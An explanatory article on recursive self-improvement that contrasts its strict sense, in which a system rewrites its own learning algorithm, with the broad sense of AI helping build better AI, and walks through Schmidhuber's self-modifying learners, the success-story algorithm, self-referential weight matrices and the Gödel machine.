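# Recursive self-improvement in Schmidhuber's sense, and how it differs from agents improved by an external learning loop

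## What does recursive self-improvement mean, and why do people use the term differently?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the idea that an artificial intelligence (AI) could improve AI systems, including itself, and that each improvement could help with the next. People use the term in a strict and a broad sense. In the strict sense, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has developed since 1987, a single system rewrites its own learning algorithm, the procedure that turns its experience into lasting changes in behaviour, so that one rewrite affects how the system makes later ones. In the broad sense, it covers any process in which AI helps produce better AI. A language model that writes part of the code for training its successor counts, even if human engineers choose the training method, run it and decide whether the result is good enough to release.

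One speaker may therefore call an event recursive self-improvement while another calls it ordinary engineering. In September 2026, Huamani and Ortutay of the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that the leading AI companies define the term differently. Some use it whenever any feedback from AI is used to improve a model, while others use it only when AI does the work fully autonomously. The experts they interviewed also differed. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said that a kind of recursive self-improvement had been under way for years, because people use one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, counted recursive self-improvement as autonomous only when an AI designs its next version,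 which then designs the one after that.

### What the companies mean

*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects the wording of 28 publications on this and related ideas, from 1965 to June 2026. In one of the latest, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic reserve the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and they add that no such system exists yet. Clark used the term more loosely in his newsletter the same month, describing a "maximalist" version, in which a system autonomously designs its successor, and a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies' productivity speeds up and the gains compound. Neither version mentions a learning algorithm that the system itself can rewrite.

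The figures companies publish mostly concern the prosaic version. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a newsletter article from June 2026, the phrase "recursive self-improvement" spread on social media after Anthropic reported that Claude wrote 80 percent of the company's code, up from less than 5 percent before the preview release of its coding tool, Claude Code. By September, according to the Los Angeles Times article, Anthropic said that Claude led 26 percent of its model research and development. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task when it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. These percentages measure how much of the labour the models do, not who can change the training method or the tests that a new model has to pass.

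Other companies use the term differently. OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, and it refers separately to "full RSI", which it does not yet know how to reach safely. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that each of xAI's Grok models builds the next, but conceded that people still took part. Latent Space reported that many readers took a July post by the researcher Lilian Weng as moving the idea away from models that modify their own weights and towards the software around the model.

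### Good's argument

The idea is much older than the phrase. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

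Good gave no algorithm and did not specify how the machine would represent its own design, find a change worth making, or check that the change was an improvement. Schmidhuber (2026) makes this point in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* to support his own claim to the first concrete algorithms. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey he co-authored, also calls Good's proposal a conceptual idea without a mathematical or algorithmic framework. Schmidhuber has an obvious interest in the matter, but Good's text supports him. Good's proposal also fits the broad sense of the term better than the strict one, since his machine designs other machines and need never alter itself.

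Hall (2007) recalls in *Self-improving AI* that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research got its name, had already listed self-improvement as a topic for study before Good wrote about it. Attempts over the next half-century failed, and sceptics came to call the belief that an AI could improve itself indefinitely the "bootstrap fallacy".

### A coding agent that fails a test

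The terms for the parts of such systems are easiest to learn from an example. Suppose a company uses a coding agent, a system that reads a description of a software fault, edits the code and runs tests. Someone asks it to repair a billing program, and the repair fails a test for 29 February. The agent should do better the next time a task involves dates.

The agent is built around a language model, a neural network. Its *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine what the network computes. By itself, the model only turns input text into output text. The *scaffold*, also called a harness, is everything engineers put around the model to make it an agent: the prompts that instruct it, the memory that holds its notes, the tools it uses to open files and run tests, and the control code that determines what happens next. The control code is a *program* in the everyday sense,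 a list of instructions that a programmer can read and edit line by line. Schmidhuber has argued since 1990 that a network's weights are its program too, although a programmer can learn very little by reading them. The *substrate* is what a system runs on and could in principle change: its program, its weights and, in the widest sense, its hardware.

After the failed test, the agent may read the error message, try again and succeed, but it keeps nothing from that success once the session ends. A lasting gain requires a change to the scaffold or the weights, and the component that proposes and makes the change is the *improver*. The improver might be the same language model, instructed to add the note "check date code against leap years" to the agent's memory. In that case the agent contains a *frozen model*, one whose weights don't change, and the next attempt goes better only because the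 model's input now includes the note. The improver could also be a training program that adjusts the weights to make repairs like the failed one less likely.

Either change might do harm. With the note in memory, the agent could waste time on dates when the fault lies elsewhere. An *evaluator* therefore scores the changed agent, for example by running it on fifty old tasks and counting the repairs that pass. An *acceptance rule* then determines whether the change stays, for example only if the count goes up. Either one can fail while the other works. An accurate evaluator is of little use if the rule accepts every change that doesn't lower the score by more than five points.

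The whole procedure, from the failed test to the note that stays in memory, is the agent's learning algorithm. If it sits in files that the agent cannot edit, the agent improves through an *external learning loop*. However many notes the agent collects, it produces each one in the same way. If the agent can edit the procedure, it might replace "write a note after each failure" with "compare each failure with the last twenty, and write down only what they share". The new procedure then shapes every later note and every later proposal to change the procedure again. This feedback makes the improvement recursive in the strict sense.

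In EURISKO, an early self-modifying program, the improver was largely inside the system, but a person did much of the evaluation. Douglas Lenat built the program in the early 1980s. It stored its own rules of thumb for solving problems as code and could generate, modify and test them. But Schmidhuber objected in 1987, as Ren and colleagues recount, that EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and weeded out unproductive rules by hand.

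### The same parts in symbols

Ren and colleagues write an agent at time *t* as a pair:

Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ)

Here θₜ (theta) stands for the model's weights and Σₜ (sigma) for the scaffold, which consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. A third quantity, Xₜ, holds what the agent keeps only for the current task, such as an intermediate plan or an error message. Xₜ is not part of the pair because the agent usually discards it when the task ends. A coding agent that recovers from an error within one session has changed only Xₜ, so it has not improved itself.

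Self-improvement is then an operator U that produces the next version of the agent:

Aₜ₊₁ = U(A₁, …, Aₜ; E(πₜ; Σₜ, Cₜ))

The inner part, E, is a run of the agent. The agent applies its policy πₜ, the behaviour that its weights and scaffold jointly produce, to a set of tasks Cₜ, and the run yields a signal, such as a record of failures, a critique or a proposed edit. U takes that signal, together with the present and earlier versions of the agent, and makes a lasting change to the agent, though a later step may undo it. If U changes θ but not Σ, the paper calls this foundation model improvement, which is slow and expensive but affects the agent's behaviour across many tasks. If U changes Σ but not θ, the paper calls this scaffolding improvement, which is usually faster and easier to reverse. The note about leap years is an example of scaffolding improvement.

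The formula does not require U to be part of A. Ren and colleagues call the operator "self-induced", meaning that the signal comes from the agent's own activity, and they explicitly allow an external optimisation procedure to do the updating. An agent in an external learning loop can therefore satisfy their formal definition. Their introduction, however, describes self-improvement as a system's capacity to inspect, evaluate and modify its own optimisation mechanisms, which is close to the strict sense. The wording of this survey, which Schmidhuber co-authored, thus covers both senses.

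The formalism includes the strict sense as a special case. An agent can store a routine that edits the agent's own configuration, such as one that rewrites its prompts or patches its control code. Because the routine is stored in Σ or θ, the agent can edit the routine in the same way. U then operates on at least part of itself.

### Who first used the phrase

The term "recursive self-improvement" did not come from the people who wrote the early algorithms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, claimed in a mailing-list message of November 1999 to have invented the term "seed AI", for an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it (Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: seed AI*). Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long report on how to build a benevolent AI, used "recursive self-enhancement" in the opening pages.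 "Recursive self-improvement" appears in the abstract he posted on 21 April 2002 with the draft of a book chapter, Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. Cunningham lists this chapter as the source of the term but dates it to 2007, when it was printed, so the phrase is at least five years older than his list suggests. Yudkowsky or someone else may have used it even earlier.

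Two months before he posted the abstract, Yudkowsky (2002) had already separated internal from external improvement in *Re: Seed AI milestones*, which distinguished "strongly" from "weakly" self-improving processes. His examples of the weak kind were human culture and human evolution. In both, an external process that was already powerful worked on a growing store of material but did not become more powerful itself over the period. People accumulated knowledge, which made further knowledge easier to gain, but the brain's hardware stayed the same. He classed ordinary learning as weak, including that of a brain whose low-level learning algorithms are fixed, and "recursively self-enhancing" minds as strong. He warned against inferring the growth curve of one kind from that of the other. By that standard, much of what companies now report as recursive self-improvement would be weak self-improvement.

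Schmidhuber's early work used terms other than "recursive self-improvement". His 1987 diploma thesis was titled *Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning*, with a subtitle about "learning how to learn". *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber described the program as "self-referential" and "self-improving", and argued that a proof in favour of one modification also covers the later modifications it affects, "in recursive fashion". The 2006 revision of the paper does not contain the exact phrase "recursive self-improvement".

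Schmidhuber applied the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) to this work afterwards. In slides from 2016, he gave almost the definition he uses today under the heading "Radical L2L", for learning to learn, and added "RSI" in brackets. In a talk the following January, he listed "My concrete algorithms for RSI: 1987, 93, 94, 2003" (Schmidhuber, 2017). The name was still not settled in December 2020, when *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* surveyed the same publications and called the Gödel machine "mathematically optimal metalearning" (Schmidhuber, 2020). The September 2026 version calls it "mathematically optimal RSI".

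Whether the early systems fit the strict definition depends on how they worked, not on the change of name. The concept predates the label. In the Gödel machine paper, Schmidhuber defined a *self-modifying policy* as one that contains modifiable parts of its own learning algorithm, so it can modify the way it modifies itself. He credited the term to work he published with two colleagues in 1997.

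## How did Schmidhuber's first self-modifying learners work?

In his technical note of September 2026, Schmidhuber says that true recursive self-improvement requires an initial learning algorithm written in a universal programming language, which must include instructions that can change the algorithm itself in any computable way. This self-changing code must also run within a framework that lets only "useful" changes survive. The code is the improver, and the framework supplies the evaluator and the acceptance rule.

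A language is *universal* if it can express any program that a computer could run, given enough time and memory. Python is universal, unlike a settings menu. If the coding agent that failed on 29 February can change only the number of notes it keeps, it can try a few dozen variants of one learning procedure. If it can rewrite the Python file that contains the procedure, it can in principle reach any learning procedure that can be programmed. But it may never find a good one, because most random edits to a working program break it.

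Schmidhuber excludes two techniques that other researchers often call learning to learn. One is transfer learning, in which a network trained on one set of images learns a new set faster. The network starts from better weights, but the algorithm that adjusts them is unchanged. The other is the automatic tuning of a few settings, such as how often an evolutionary algorithm makes random mutations. The rest of the algorithm stays as the programmer wrote it. Schmidhuber (1994), in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, objected that adding a level of tuning like this usually just postpones the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which earlier changes contributed to later success.

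### The 1987 thesis and EURISKO

Schmidhuber's diploma thesis grew out of a project with two fellow students, Dickmanns and Winklhofer. They used a genetic algorithm to evolve programs in the language Prolog, a technique now known as genetic programming. The computer scored a population of programs on a task, then made new programs from the better ones by mutation (random edits) and crossover (swapping pieces between two programs). Both operations were crude and never improved.

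In the thesis, Schmidhuber applied genetic programming to itself, which he called *meta-evolution*. He added a second population of programs that modified the ordinary ones, and he scored each modifier by how well the programs it produced performed. A third population modified the modifiers, and so on without limit.

However many levels a programmer builds, nothing improves the top one. Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis also proposed a way to combine all the levels into one, using what he called Prototypical Self-Referential Associating Learning Mechanisms, or PSALMs. These were reinforcement learners, systems that learn from rewards, and were meant to work on their own learning methods as well as on the task. Schmidhuber implemented a simple self-referential language to illustrate the idea, but he did not demonstrate a system improving its own learning. He conceded in the thesis's abstract that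 the results showed no concrete case of self-reference, and that the available computers were clearly too weak to make one likely. He estimates that computing was about 100 million times more expensive then than it is now. In 1994 he added that the thesis had lacked a convincing method of credit assignment.

Lenat had already tried to let a program change its own control code. In his 1983 paper *EURISKO*, he explained that the program stored its main loop in the same editable form as its rules of thumb. The loop selected a task, carried it out and reviewed the result. Lenat had originally wanted the program to make meaningful changes to this loop, but the attempts always resulted in bugs. He kept the arrangement because it had other uses, such as helping the program detect when it might be stuck in an infinite loop.

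EURISKO's successful edits were therefore mostly to its rules of thumb, and it still needed its user to help judge them. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, argued that no earlier system had judged changes by measuring how they affected the speed of later reward, which their own learner did automatically.

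### A policy that can change itself

Schmidhuber introduced learners with self-modifying policies in 1994 under the name *incremental self-improvement*. Each learner has a single life, with no resets between attempts at a task.

In a small version from the 1997 paper, the learner's program is a row of 50 cells, and each cell has a probability for each of seven possible entries. The learner moves along the row, draws entries according to these probabilities, and executes the instructions they form. Four of the instructions add, subtract, multiply or copy numbers in a working memory, and a fifth jumps back to the start of the row. The sixth, IncProb, raises one of the probabilities by 15 percent and scales down the others in the same cell. The seventh, EndSelfMod, ends a series of such changes.

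The table of probabilities is the policy. At the start, all the probabilities in a cell are equal, so the learner behaves randomly and sometimes executes IncProb. Because IncProb is itself one of the seven entries, executing it can raise or lower the chance that the learner will use it again, and can affect which cells later uses will alter. The instructions that lead up to a change in the table are, for that moment, the learning algorithm, and the learner has no separate module for learning or for learning to learn. No probability can fall below 0.001, so every instruction remains possible.

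### The success-story algorithm

Most of the early changes are useless or harmful, and the learner needs a way to get rid of them. The *success-story algorithm* does this by comparing rates of reward. It keeps its records on a stack, a store from which the last item in is the first to come out, and it works as follows:

1. At a checkpoint, the algorithm puts the current time and the total reward so far on the stack.
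2. Before each later change to the policy, it adds a copy of the probabilities that are about to change.
3. At the next evaluation, it calculates the reward per unit of time since the latest checkpoint. It compares this with the rate since the checkpoint before that or, if there is none, since the start of the learner's life.
4. If the rate since the latest checkpoint is higher, the changes stay, and the algorithm adds a new checkpoint. If not, it restores the old probabilities, removes the latest checkpoint and repeats the comparison with the ones that remain.

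Suppose a learner has earned a total reward of 20 by time 100. It changed its policy at time 40, when the total was 5, and again at time 80, when the total was 16, with a checkpoint just before each change.

| Measured from | Reward since then | Time since then | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of life | 20 | 100 | 0.20 |
| Time 40 | 15 | 60 | 0.25 |
| Time 80 | 4 | 20 | 0.20 |

The algorithm checks the later change first. The learner has earned 0.20 per step since time 80, less than the 0.25 it has averaged since time 40, so the algorithm undoes the later change. It then compares 0.25 with the lifetime average of 0.20 and keeps the change from time 40. But if the learner earned nothing more until time 200, its rate since time 40 would drop to 15/160, or about 0.094. The lifetime average would then be 0.10, so the algorithm would undo this change too.

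In general, let R(t) be the total reward up to the present time t, and let v₁, v₂ and so on be the times of the surviving checkpoints, oldest first. After each evaluation they satisfy

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(v₁))/(t − v₁) < (R(t) − R(v₂))/(t − v₂) < …

In other words, reward has come faster since each surviving checkpoint than since any earlier one.

The reward since a checkpoint includes reward the learner received after later changes. A change that brings no reward directly can therefore survive if it makes later, rewarding changes more likely. A rule based only on reward can thus favour better ways of learning. The time the learner spends modifying and evaluating itself also counts, so a slow learning method has to bring enough extra reward to make up for the time it takes.

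The policy can influence when an evaluation takes place. EndSelfMod marks the end of a series of changes, and the evaluation waits until the learner has received more rewards. In 1994, Schmidhuber justified allowing a delay on the grounds that rewards may arrive late and that two changes may help together although each would do harm alone. Schmidhuber (2011) wrote in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* that the agent learns to extend its evaluations until the reward statistics are reliable.

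However, the policy cannot change the comparison used to accept changes, which Schmidhuber called "unmodifiable" in the 1994 report, and the reward comes from the environment. His strict definition therefore allows a fixed acceptance rule, as long as the system can rewrite the code that makes the changes.

### What the experiments found

Schmidhuber and colleagues tested the seven-instruction learner on a series of arithmetic problems. In each trial it received random numbers x, y and z and had to leave the value of a function of them in a particular memory cell. An answer within 0.0001 of the correct value earned a reward of 1, and any other answer earned nothing. The first function was x + y, the second was x + y − z, and the remaining three raised x + y − z to the second, fourth and eighth powers. The researchers gradually moved to harder functions as the learner's reward accelerated.

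After about 100 million trials, the learner could compute the hardest function almost perfectly. Random search would have needed about 10¹⁷ trials on average, roughly a billion times as many. The learner made about 500,000 changes to itself, of which only about 200 were still in force at the end. It used IncProb much more often soon after the start than near the end, when there was little left to learn.

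Random search is a weak baseline, though, and it had no easier problems to learn from first. The experiment also didn't include a learner that could change its arithmetic but had a fixed way of making changes. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from learning and how much from learning to learn. Schmidhuber and colleagues had difficulty working out how much the system used self-modification to improve self-modification. Their language was also less general than the one from 1994, and its seven instructions did not include a conditional jump, which lets a program choose its next step by comparing two values.

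The 1994 language was universal within the limits of the computer's memory. In one task, an agent had to cross a 9-by-6 grid with obstacles to reach a goal. This took 12,637 time steps on average when Schmidhuber switched off the probability-changing instructions, but with them on, the average had fallen to 79.7 by the end of a billion-step run. Switching off these instructions also switched off all learning, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of learning to learn either.

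A second task from 1994 provides more direct evidence of self-reference. The learner had to write the correct numbers into 30 variables. At one point the stack held 167 saved changes, five of which had altered the probability of a self-modifying instruction in a single cell. The learner was therefore changing how it modified itself, and some of those changes survived. It is unknown how much they contributed to its final performance.

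Another experiment in the 1997 paper isolated the effect of the success-story algorithm. An agent searched a maze for a growing set of goals, using a fixed learning method written by the researchers. Each time the agent found a program that reached a goal, the method made the instructions in that program more likely in future searches. Over a whole simulation, the agent needed 1.82 million steps without the success-story algorithm and 0.87 million with it. The algorithm left 63 changes in place, compared with 996 when nothing was undone. This agent did not improve itself in the strict sense, because it could not rewrite its learning method, but the result shows that a rule for undoing changes can help even without that ability.

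The most demanding task involved two self-modifying agents, two keys and two doors. One agent had to find a key and open a door for the other, which then had to find the second key and open the door to the goal. At first, an agent reached the goal only about once every 300,000 cycles. Across 130,000 trials, the average trial length fell by a factor of 60. Several variants of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed to solve the task.

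### What a single lifetime can show about cause

The success-story algorithm has only one measurement for each change, the rate of reward since it was made, so it cannot determine whether the change caused that rate. In the worked example, the figures would be the same if the environment had simply started giving more reward at time 40. To test for cause, an experimenter could run two copies of the learner from time 40 in identical worlds, one with the change and one without. A learner with a single life cannot do this, because restoring its old probabilities does not return the world to its earlier state.

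Schmidhuber acknowledged in 1994 that the system would never have proof that a particular change had caused an increase in reward. A useless change can survive because a good one soon follows and raises the average reward for both, while a good change can be lost because the environment gets harsher for unrelated reasons. He argued that such mistakes need not be fatal, since the learner can always undo or override a change later.

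The inequalities hold in any environment, but they describe only the past. A learner whose changes have all been undone also satisfies them. Schmidhuber and colleagues could not guarantee how fast the learner would improve, or that it would find the best policy. They assumed that changes that had passed every evaluation so far would remain useful, whereas the Gödel machine requires a proof before it makes a change.

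### Neural networks that change their own weights

In 1993, Schmidhuber published a neural version of his self-modifying learner, called the *self-referential weight matrix*. An ordinary network's weights stay fixed once training ends. This network has extra outputs that let it select and change any of its own weights, and extra inputs that let it read its weights and receive feedback on its performance. Because the weights determine what the outputs do, the network can also change how it changes its weights.

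The network still needs suitable starting weights. An outside procedure, gradient descent, finds them by repeatedly adjusting each weight to reduce the error. By 1994, Schmidhuber was dissatisfied with this method. Gradient descent can get stuck at a mediocre solution, and it requires training sequences that the experimenter can repeat, so it cannot take a learner's whole history into account.

The 1993 work was largely theoretical. When Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, returned to the idea, they found few if any practical studies of such networks. The original network changed its weights individually, by address. Theirs can change many at once. At each step, the weight matrix W turns an input x into four things:

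yₜ, kₜ, qₜ, βₜ = Wₜ₋₁ φ(xₜ)

Here y is the network's ordinary output, and the other three specify a change to W. The key k identifies the response that is to change, the query q is used to look up a new response, and β sets the size of the change:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + σ(βₜ) (Wₜ₋₁ φ(qₜ) − Wₜ₋₁ φ(kₜ)) ⊗ φ(kₜ)

The functions φ and σ keep the numbers within a suitable range. The large brackets contain the difference between the response to the query and the response to the key. The symbol ⊗ stands for the outer product, which combines two lists of numbers into a table of weight changes. The altered matrix then produces the next key, query and step size. Gradient descent trains only the initial matrix, W₀.

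Irie and colleagues compared this network with DeltaNet, a similar design in which one part changes the weights of another but keeps its own weights fixed after training. In a standard test with photographs, the networks saw a few labelled examples of five classes and then classified a new picture. Both got 47.0 percent right after one example per class. After five, the self-referential network scored 61.4 percent and DeltaNet 62.7 percent. The self-referential network did better when the task changed without warning from handwritten characters to photographs, scoring 53.3 percent on the photographs against DeltaNet's 50.4 percent.

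The researchers also trained networks on six video games at once and tested them on new levels. The self-referential network had a normalised score of 20.0, compared with 15.3 for a version that could not modify itself. DeltaNet scored 18.6, which differs from the self-referential network's score by less than the variation between runs. Self-modification helped, but the games provide little evidence that a network does better when it can modify all of its weights instead of only some.

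These experiments measured how well a network adapts within one sequence of images or one episode of a game. In the games, the weights returned to W₀ after each episode, so the network's changes never accumulated over a lifetime. The experiments did not measure whether later changes were better than earlier ones. Irie and colleagues left tasks that measure self-improvement to future work and warned that the network's changes might not preserve the objective it was trained for. The design also has no counterpart to the success-story algorithm. Gradient descent favours useful changes during training, but after training nothing checks or undoes a change.

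### Removing the outer optimiser

Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, tried to do without gradient descent. They began with a network much like the one Irie and colleagues used, but gave it random weights. The network changes itself as it runs for 1,000 steps, and the resulting version joins a pool. The method then picks a version from the pool for the next run, choosing those with a higher average reward more often. They called this *fitness monotonic execution*.

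Versions of the network come to differ because their actions and environment are partly random, and each version modifies itself in response to what happens. No outside procedure calculates weight changes or adds random mutations. A network with fixed weights and enough memory could represent the same behaviour, but without an optimiser nothing would set those weights, so the method uses a network that can change all of its own weights. The success-story algorithm follows a single line of changes and undoes some of them when reward slows down, whereas fitness monotonic execution keeps many lines, which makes it easier to run in parallel.

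Kirsch and Schmidhuber first gave the network a choice between two levers, one that always gave a reward of 1 and one that always gave 0. After about 40 rounds of self-modification and selection, the network always chose the lever that gave 1. Hill climbing, which adds random noise to the weights and keeps the best result, did equally well. In a second version, the levers swapped roles at random intervals, and the network learned to switch too, provided it received the reward as an input.

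On Cartpole, where the learner balances a pole on a moving cart, the self-modifying network improved faster than hill climbing and eventually kept the pole up for about 100 steps. Kirsch and Schmidhuber took this as a sign that the method selected better ways of self-modifying as well as better policies. That is plausible, but the network's changes may have suited the task better than random noise from the beginning. Settling this would require comparing the changes that early and late versions make when they start from equally good policies.

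Kirsch and Schmidhuber left open whether fitness monotonic execution is itself a minimal kind of outer optimiser. An optimiser usually determines how a solution changes, and here the network does that itself. But the network does not control the selection rule or its own hand-designed architecture.

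## How does a Gödel machine decide to rewrite itself?

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003 and revised until 2006, rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected reward. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. It uses a proof about future reward where the success-story algorithm uses a fixed comparison of past rewards, and a rewrite can change the code that finds and accepts proofs. The 2006 paper is purely mathematical and reports no experiments.

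### The machine and its goal

The machine has a single life of T time steps, or cycles, and T may be unknown. Its state at time t, written s(t), is a string of bits that represents everything in its storage. In each cycle the hardware performs one elementary operation, following a fixed rule F that depends on the machine's state and the state of its environment:

s(t) = F(s(t−1), Env(t−1))

The string includes a clock, *time*, that the hardware advances; inputs from the environment, x; outputs, y, such as control signals for a robot; and the software, p. The initial software, p(1), has two parts that share the machine's computing time. The initial problem solver, e(1), interacts with the environment and may be any existing method, such as a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The proof searcher looks for useful ways to rewrite p.

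The *utility function* is the formal measure of success by which a change counts as an improvement. Schmidhuber's main example is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u(s, Env) = E_μ[ r(time) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here r is the reward in each cycle, μ gives the probabilities of the environment's reactions, and E_μ is the expected value, an average weighted by those probabilities. μ may be unknown except that it belongs to a given set of possibilities. Because the sum runs to the end of the machine's life, time spent on proofs reduces the expected total whenever the machine could have used that time to earn reward.

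The user can choose a different function, such as one that measures the worst case instead of the average. Schmidhuber suggested making the machine look for a short route through a network by giving it a single reward at time T, equal to 1 divided by the length of the best route found by then. The reward for settling a mathematical conjecture quickly could be 1/t, where t is the time the machine takes to produce and verify a proof.

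### How the program describes itself

To prove anything about its own future, the machine needs axioms, statements that it accepts without proof. The initial software contains six kinds:

| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each operation changes the state | Unless the program jumps, the number of the next instruction goes up by 1 |
| Reward | What inputs earn and operations cost | Total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are 11 |
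| Environment | How the environment may react to outputs | The reactions follow some computable probability distribution |
| Uncertainty | Probability theory, arithmetic and the handling of strings | The rules for calculating an expected value |
| Initial state | What the storage contained at the start, including p(1) | Bits 7 to 9 were 010 at time 1 |
| Utility | The overall goal | The formula for u |

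The initial-state axioms describe p(1) but are also part of it, which looks circular. If a program had to store a complete copy of itself, that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end.

Programmers avoid this regress in *quines*, programs that print their own source code. The trick also works in English:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

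Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole line, including the quotation marks. The quoted part is only about half of the line, but they use it twice, once as plain text and once as a quotation. In the same way, a program can store a short recipe for reconstructing its code and use it to generate exact statements about any part of that code whenever a proof requires them.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) explain in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that the mathematician John von Neumann used the same idea in his design for a machine that builds copies of itself. One component follows a blueprint to build a new machine, and another copies the blueprint without interpreting it. The general result is Kleene's second recursion theorem. For any computable way of transforming programs, some program behaves exactly like its transformed version. Self-description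 is therefore not an obstacle to building a Gödel machine.

### From a proof to a rewrite

A proof is a list of theorems in which each entry is an axiom or follows from earlier entries by a rule of inference. The searcher tests *proof techniques*, programs that write proofs. A technique can read any part of the machine's state, including the searcher's code, but it can change the proof only through a few special instructions. These add an axiom, apply a rule of inference, delete a theorem to free up space, or record an observation. None of them can insert an incorrect theorem, so the machine has little left to verify once a proof is complete.

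The instruction that records observations lets the machine use information it gathers while running. If four memory cells now contain 1001, a proof technique can use it to add this fact as a theorem, labelled with the time of the reading, without deriving it from the machine's initial state. The instruction first checks that reading the cells will not change them.

A technique also writes a candidate program called *switchprog*, which would carry out the rewrite. The machine runs switchprog only if it finds a proof of a *target theorem*, which has this form:

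u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

The *switchbit* starts at 0, which leaves the current software running. If it is set to 1, the machine hands control to switchprog at time t₁. The symbol ⊕ means "the same state, but with this bit set to this value". The formula means that the machine can expect more reward from t₁ onwards if it runs switchprog than if it keeps its current software, which would go on searching for other rewrites.

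The theorem names a specific time because the machine's state keeps changing while it checks the proof. The handover works as follows:

1. The technique calls an instruction named *check*, which tests whether the last theorem in the proof is a target theorem.
2. If it is, check works out whether it can still set the switchbit before t₁. If not, it stops and the search continues.
3. If there is enough time, check sets the switchbit to 1 and waits until the clock has passed t₁.
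4. It then transfers control to switchprog, which can rewrite everything except parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock and the input.

Suppose a proof shows that switching at cycle 5,000,000 is better than continuing, and `check` takes 20,000 cycles. If the technique calls `check` at cycle 4,900,000, `check` finishes 80,000 cycles early and the machine waits to switch. If the technique calls it at cycle 4,990,000, `check` finishes 10,000 cycles too late, and the machine needs a proof for a later switching time.

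Switchprog can rewrite the proof searcher, the stored axioms and the check itself, so the system can change its own improver, evaluator and acceptance rule. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) likewise treats the program and its proof searcher as part of the machine's changeable state.

### The Global Optimality Theorem

Schmidhuber's *Global Optimality Theorem*, which has a short proof, states that when the machine accepts a rewrite, running it now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another one. In this sense, the machine does not settle for a small gain and miss a much larger one, even though the target theorem seems to compare just one new program with the old one.

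1. At time t₁ the machine can either run switchprog or continue with its current software.
2. If it continues, it keeps searching, and it may later find a better rewrite and run that instead.
3. The utility of continuing therefore includes everything the machine would gain from later rewrites, as well as the reward it would lose while waiting for them.
4. The target theorem puts the utility of switching above the utility of continuing.
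5. If waiting were at least as good, the target theorem would be false, and the machine could not have proved it from sound axioms. Switching now is therefore better than waiting.

Suppose the machine's expected reward is 900 if it switches to program A now, and 950, with the delay included, if it waits to find a better program B. The target theorem for A is then false, so the machine does not switch to A. But if B takes so long to find that waiting is worth only 880, the machine switches to A, even though B might have been the better program to start with. It may still find B later.

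An accepted rewrite is therefore "globally optimal" only relative to what this particular searcher would find if it continued, not relative to every possible program. With a different initial searcher, waiting would have a different value, and the machine might accept a different rewrite.

The theorem also depends on the axioms, which Schmidhuber assumes are consistent. If they contradicted each other, anything would follow from them, and the machine could "prove" that a disastrous rewrite was useful. Consistent axioms can still describe the environment wrongly, in which case an accepted rewrite is optimal only for the environment they describe.

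The Global Optimality Theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. A useful rewrite may be impossible to prove useful, as Gödel's incompleteness results imply, or the proof may take longer to find than the machine's remaining lifetime. If this were true of every useful rewrite, the machine would run its initial problem solver for its whole lifetime and spend part of that time on a proof search that finds nothing. The theorem would still hold, because it applies only to rewrites that the machine accepts.

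Schmidhuber also describes a version that replaces ">" with "≥" in the target theorem. That machine rewrites itself as soon as it can prove that the change will not make things worse.

### One level instead of many

The utility in a Gödel machine's target theorem covers the rest of the machine's life, so it includes the effects of a rewrite on all later rewrites. The machine therefore does not need a hierarchy of programs that modify other programs, like the one in Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis.

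Suppose a change that reorganises the proof searcher brings no reward directly and loses the machine 1 million units of reward while it takes place. But the new searcher will find a better problem solver much sooner, which will add 5 million units. The target theorem includes both amounts, so the machine can accept the change despite the initial loss. The machine applies the same test to a change that improves how it improves its searcher. This is what Schmidhuber means when he writes that all the "meta-levels" collapse into one.

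Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, used this argument to address the worry that later rewrites could be destructive, since the first rewrite may completely replace the proof searcher. He answered that the machine makes the first rewrite only if it is provably useful for all the later changes that it affects.

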